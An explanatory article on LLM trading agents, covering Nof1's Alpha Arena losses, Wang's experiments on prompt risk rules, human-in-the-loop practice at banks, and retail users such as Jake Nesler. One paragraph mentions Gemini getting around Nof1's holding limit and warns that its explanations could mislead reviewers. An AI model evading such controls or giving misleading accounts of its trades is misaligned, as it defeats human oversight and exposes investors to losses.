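Nof1 intends to launch its platform for retail traders after Season 2. Sina takes this timing as a sign that Nof1 does not yet consider the models ready for ordinary users. Azhang told Bloomberg that giving an LLM money and "just having it go" is "not a thing yet".

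The losses are evidence that these models trade badly with Nof1's earlier harness, but that is only half of Azhang's sales argument. The same losses would have occurred if no harness could make the models profitable, so they aren't evidence that a better one would.

SUI Group says that the platform's models aim to "eclipse human and algorithmic traders". Even if they do, a trading edge sold to thousands of customers tends to disappear as they all trade on it. Jay Malavia, who co-founded Kairos, a maker of trading software for prediction markets, told Bloomberg that a firm with a working bot would not give it away. The problem is smaller if customers use the platform to automate their own strategies, as Business Standard describes, because their profits would then depend mainly on how good those strategies are.

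### Following rules without picking better stocks

Wang's experiments give good evidence that a model can follow a simple trading rule. In one study, GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine large stocks and index funds in the three historical periods described earlier. In each period, Wang ran the model twice with the ordinary prompt and twice with each of several altered prompts, giving six pairs of runs per alteration.

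One alteration was an instruction to the model to keep at least 30 percent of the account in cash when the market was "uncertain" or "risk-off", meaning investors were avoiding risk. The software supplied these labels, so the model only had to act on them. The average share of the account in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and fell in all six pairs. The account's largest drop from a peak was 9.4 points smaller.

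The table compares this rule with some of the others. All figures are average changes from the ordinary prompt, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Share in stocks | Largest fall | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| At least 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| At least 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
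| Sell any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| At most 25% of the account in one stock | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| Four risk rules together | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 |

None of the changes in return can be distinguished from zero, and no rule measurably improved the model's choice of stocks. The rules mostly changed how much it invested. Always keeping 30 percent in cash raised the return by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the market rebounded.

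In an earlier trial by Wang, three models traded with the same four risk rules. Their returns rose by 7.3 points on average, with improvements in eight of nine pairs. In the later study, the four rules lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's return by 7.5 points. Chance could explain both results, but a reader of the trial alone might have concluded that the rules made money.

GPT-5.6 Luna also cut its stock holdings by more than the cash rules required. Reaching 30 percent cash would take a cut of at most 30 percentage points, even for an account entirely in stocks, but the model cut its holdings by 36.7 points under the permanent rule. This did not break the rule, which set only a minimum for cash, but a user who wanted to keep 70 percent in stocks would have had much less than that.

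These results concern one model and one simple kind of rule. GPT-5.4 was much less reliable at following the mandatory rules in LiveMACE, where it had several to follow at once. A user doesn't have to rely on the model to respect a limit on cash or position size, because software can reject any order that exceeds the limit. Wang recommends setting such limits in both the prompt and the account.

In Alpha Arena, a firm limit on leverage would have made the losses much smaller. But an investor can get the same protection without an LLM by putting less money at risk. There is a stronger case for using an agent to carry out a strategy that already works but takes too much time to do by hand. Wang advises developers to supply the edge themselves and let the agent do the trading.

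### Banks and funds keep people in charge

Professional investors already use LLMs for much of the work around a trade. According to Business Standard, JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny are among the firms that have adopted them widely, and the industry uses them to read news, draft memos and detect fraud. For trades with real money, the motto is still "human in the loop", meaning a person supervises or approves what the system does.

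Sina describes a similar division in China. Brokers and asset managers there mostly use LLMs to extract information, track public opinion, write reports and look for signals that might predict returns. Conventional quantitative systems and human reviewers handle the trades, position sizes and risk limits. Sina sees Alpha Arena's results as confirming this approach. The losses are a reason for caution about full autonomy, but the contest barred human intervention, so it did not test whether a supervised model makes money. Zhu and colleagues' study supports the Chinese approach more directly, since conventional statistical models beat the index there more often than LLMs did.

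Human approval would also be impractical for some of the models in Alpha Arena. Qwen made about 101 trades a day in its Situational Awareness run. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours a day for that one account, while Grok's 11 would take less than an hour. A firm that required approval would therefore have to make a model like Qwen trade less, which might help more than the reviews.

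Reviewers also depend on a model's explanations, and one like Gemini produced when it got around Nof1's limit on holding could mislead them. An oversized position is easier to catch because it shows in the account.

### Retail traders hand over more of the work

Individual investors are moving faster. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported on September 29 that users of the Robinhood brokerage app would be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The trading platform Moomoo has offered agents since April. Its US chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that agents could carry out about 20 percent of the platform's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*.

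Platforms have a reason to encourage bots even if customers earn nothing extra, because exchanges make money from trading volume and bots trade often. If millions of people rely on models from two companies, many of their accounts may react to the same news in the same way. Sina reports that hedge funds worry about such herding, and about agents that keep adding to losing positions.

Some users report excellent results. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, said in the Hindustan Times article that his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. His agent looks for large options trades that probably come from institutions, and follows them. One of its trades returned more than 500 percent, so a few lucky bets could account for much of the gain. People with large gains are also more likely to talk about their results than people who lost money.

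Joel Rieger spent more than a year of evenings and weekends building an automated options program, testing strategies in simulations and following hundreds of stocks. He earned about as much as he would have in an S&P 500 fund, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälytyökalut ovat piensijoittajan ulottuvilla* (2026). Rieger wrote his code by hand. AI makes coding much quicker, but Longmore (2026) warns in *Brave New Backtest* that it also makes attractive backtests very easy to produce, so more people will mistake a false discovery for an edge.

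### Jake Nesler's cautious agent

In the cases so far, the human supervisor restrains the model, but Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, pushed his toward riskier trades. He spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thought about risk, when to buy and how much, and then gave it a simulated account with $100,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, the agent kept returning to large, established companies whose shares would barely move in a week, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it.

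According to the article, the caution comes from training data, which includes a lot of conventional financial advice. Wang's results fit this explanation. In one set of runs, Wang told three models that they could borrow to hold positions worth up to twice the account. None of them borrowed, and their positions averaged 47 percent of the account. Alpha Arena's models, by contrast, used high leverage, and much of their risk-taking probably came from Nof1's instructions.

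Nesler's agent gained about 7 percent in 30 days, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5 percent. During that time, the account fell by as much as 22 percent. An investor could have matched the return by holding the index with leverage of about 1.6, before costs, so the extra profit may have come from the extra risk. Nesler did not run a second copy of the agent without his overrides, which might have shown whether they helped.

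Nesler also gave the agent about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it was terrible at sports, but it won about 60 percent of its bets on the price of bitcoin. It still lost everything. An agent can win most of its bets and still go broke, because a contract that costs 70 cents and pays $1 loses money on average if it wins only 60 percent of the time. Nesler has published his code, but he doesn't recommend using it with real money.
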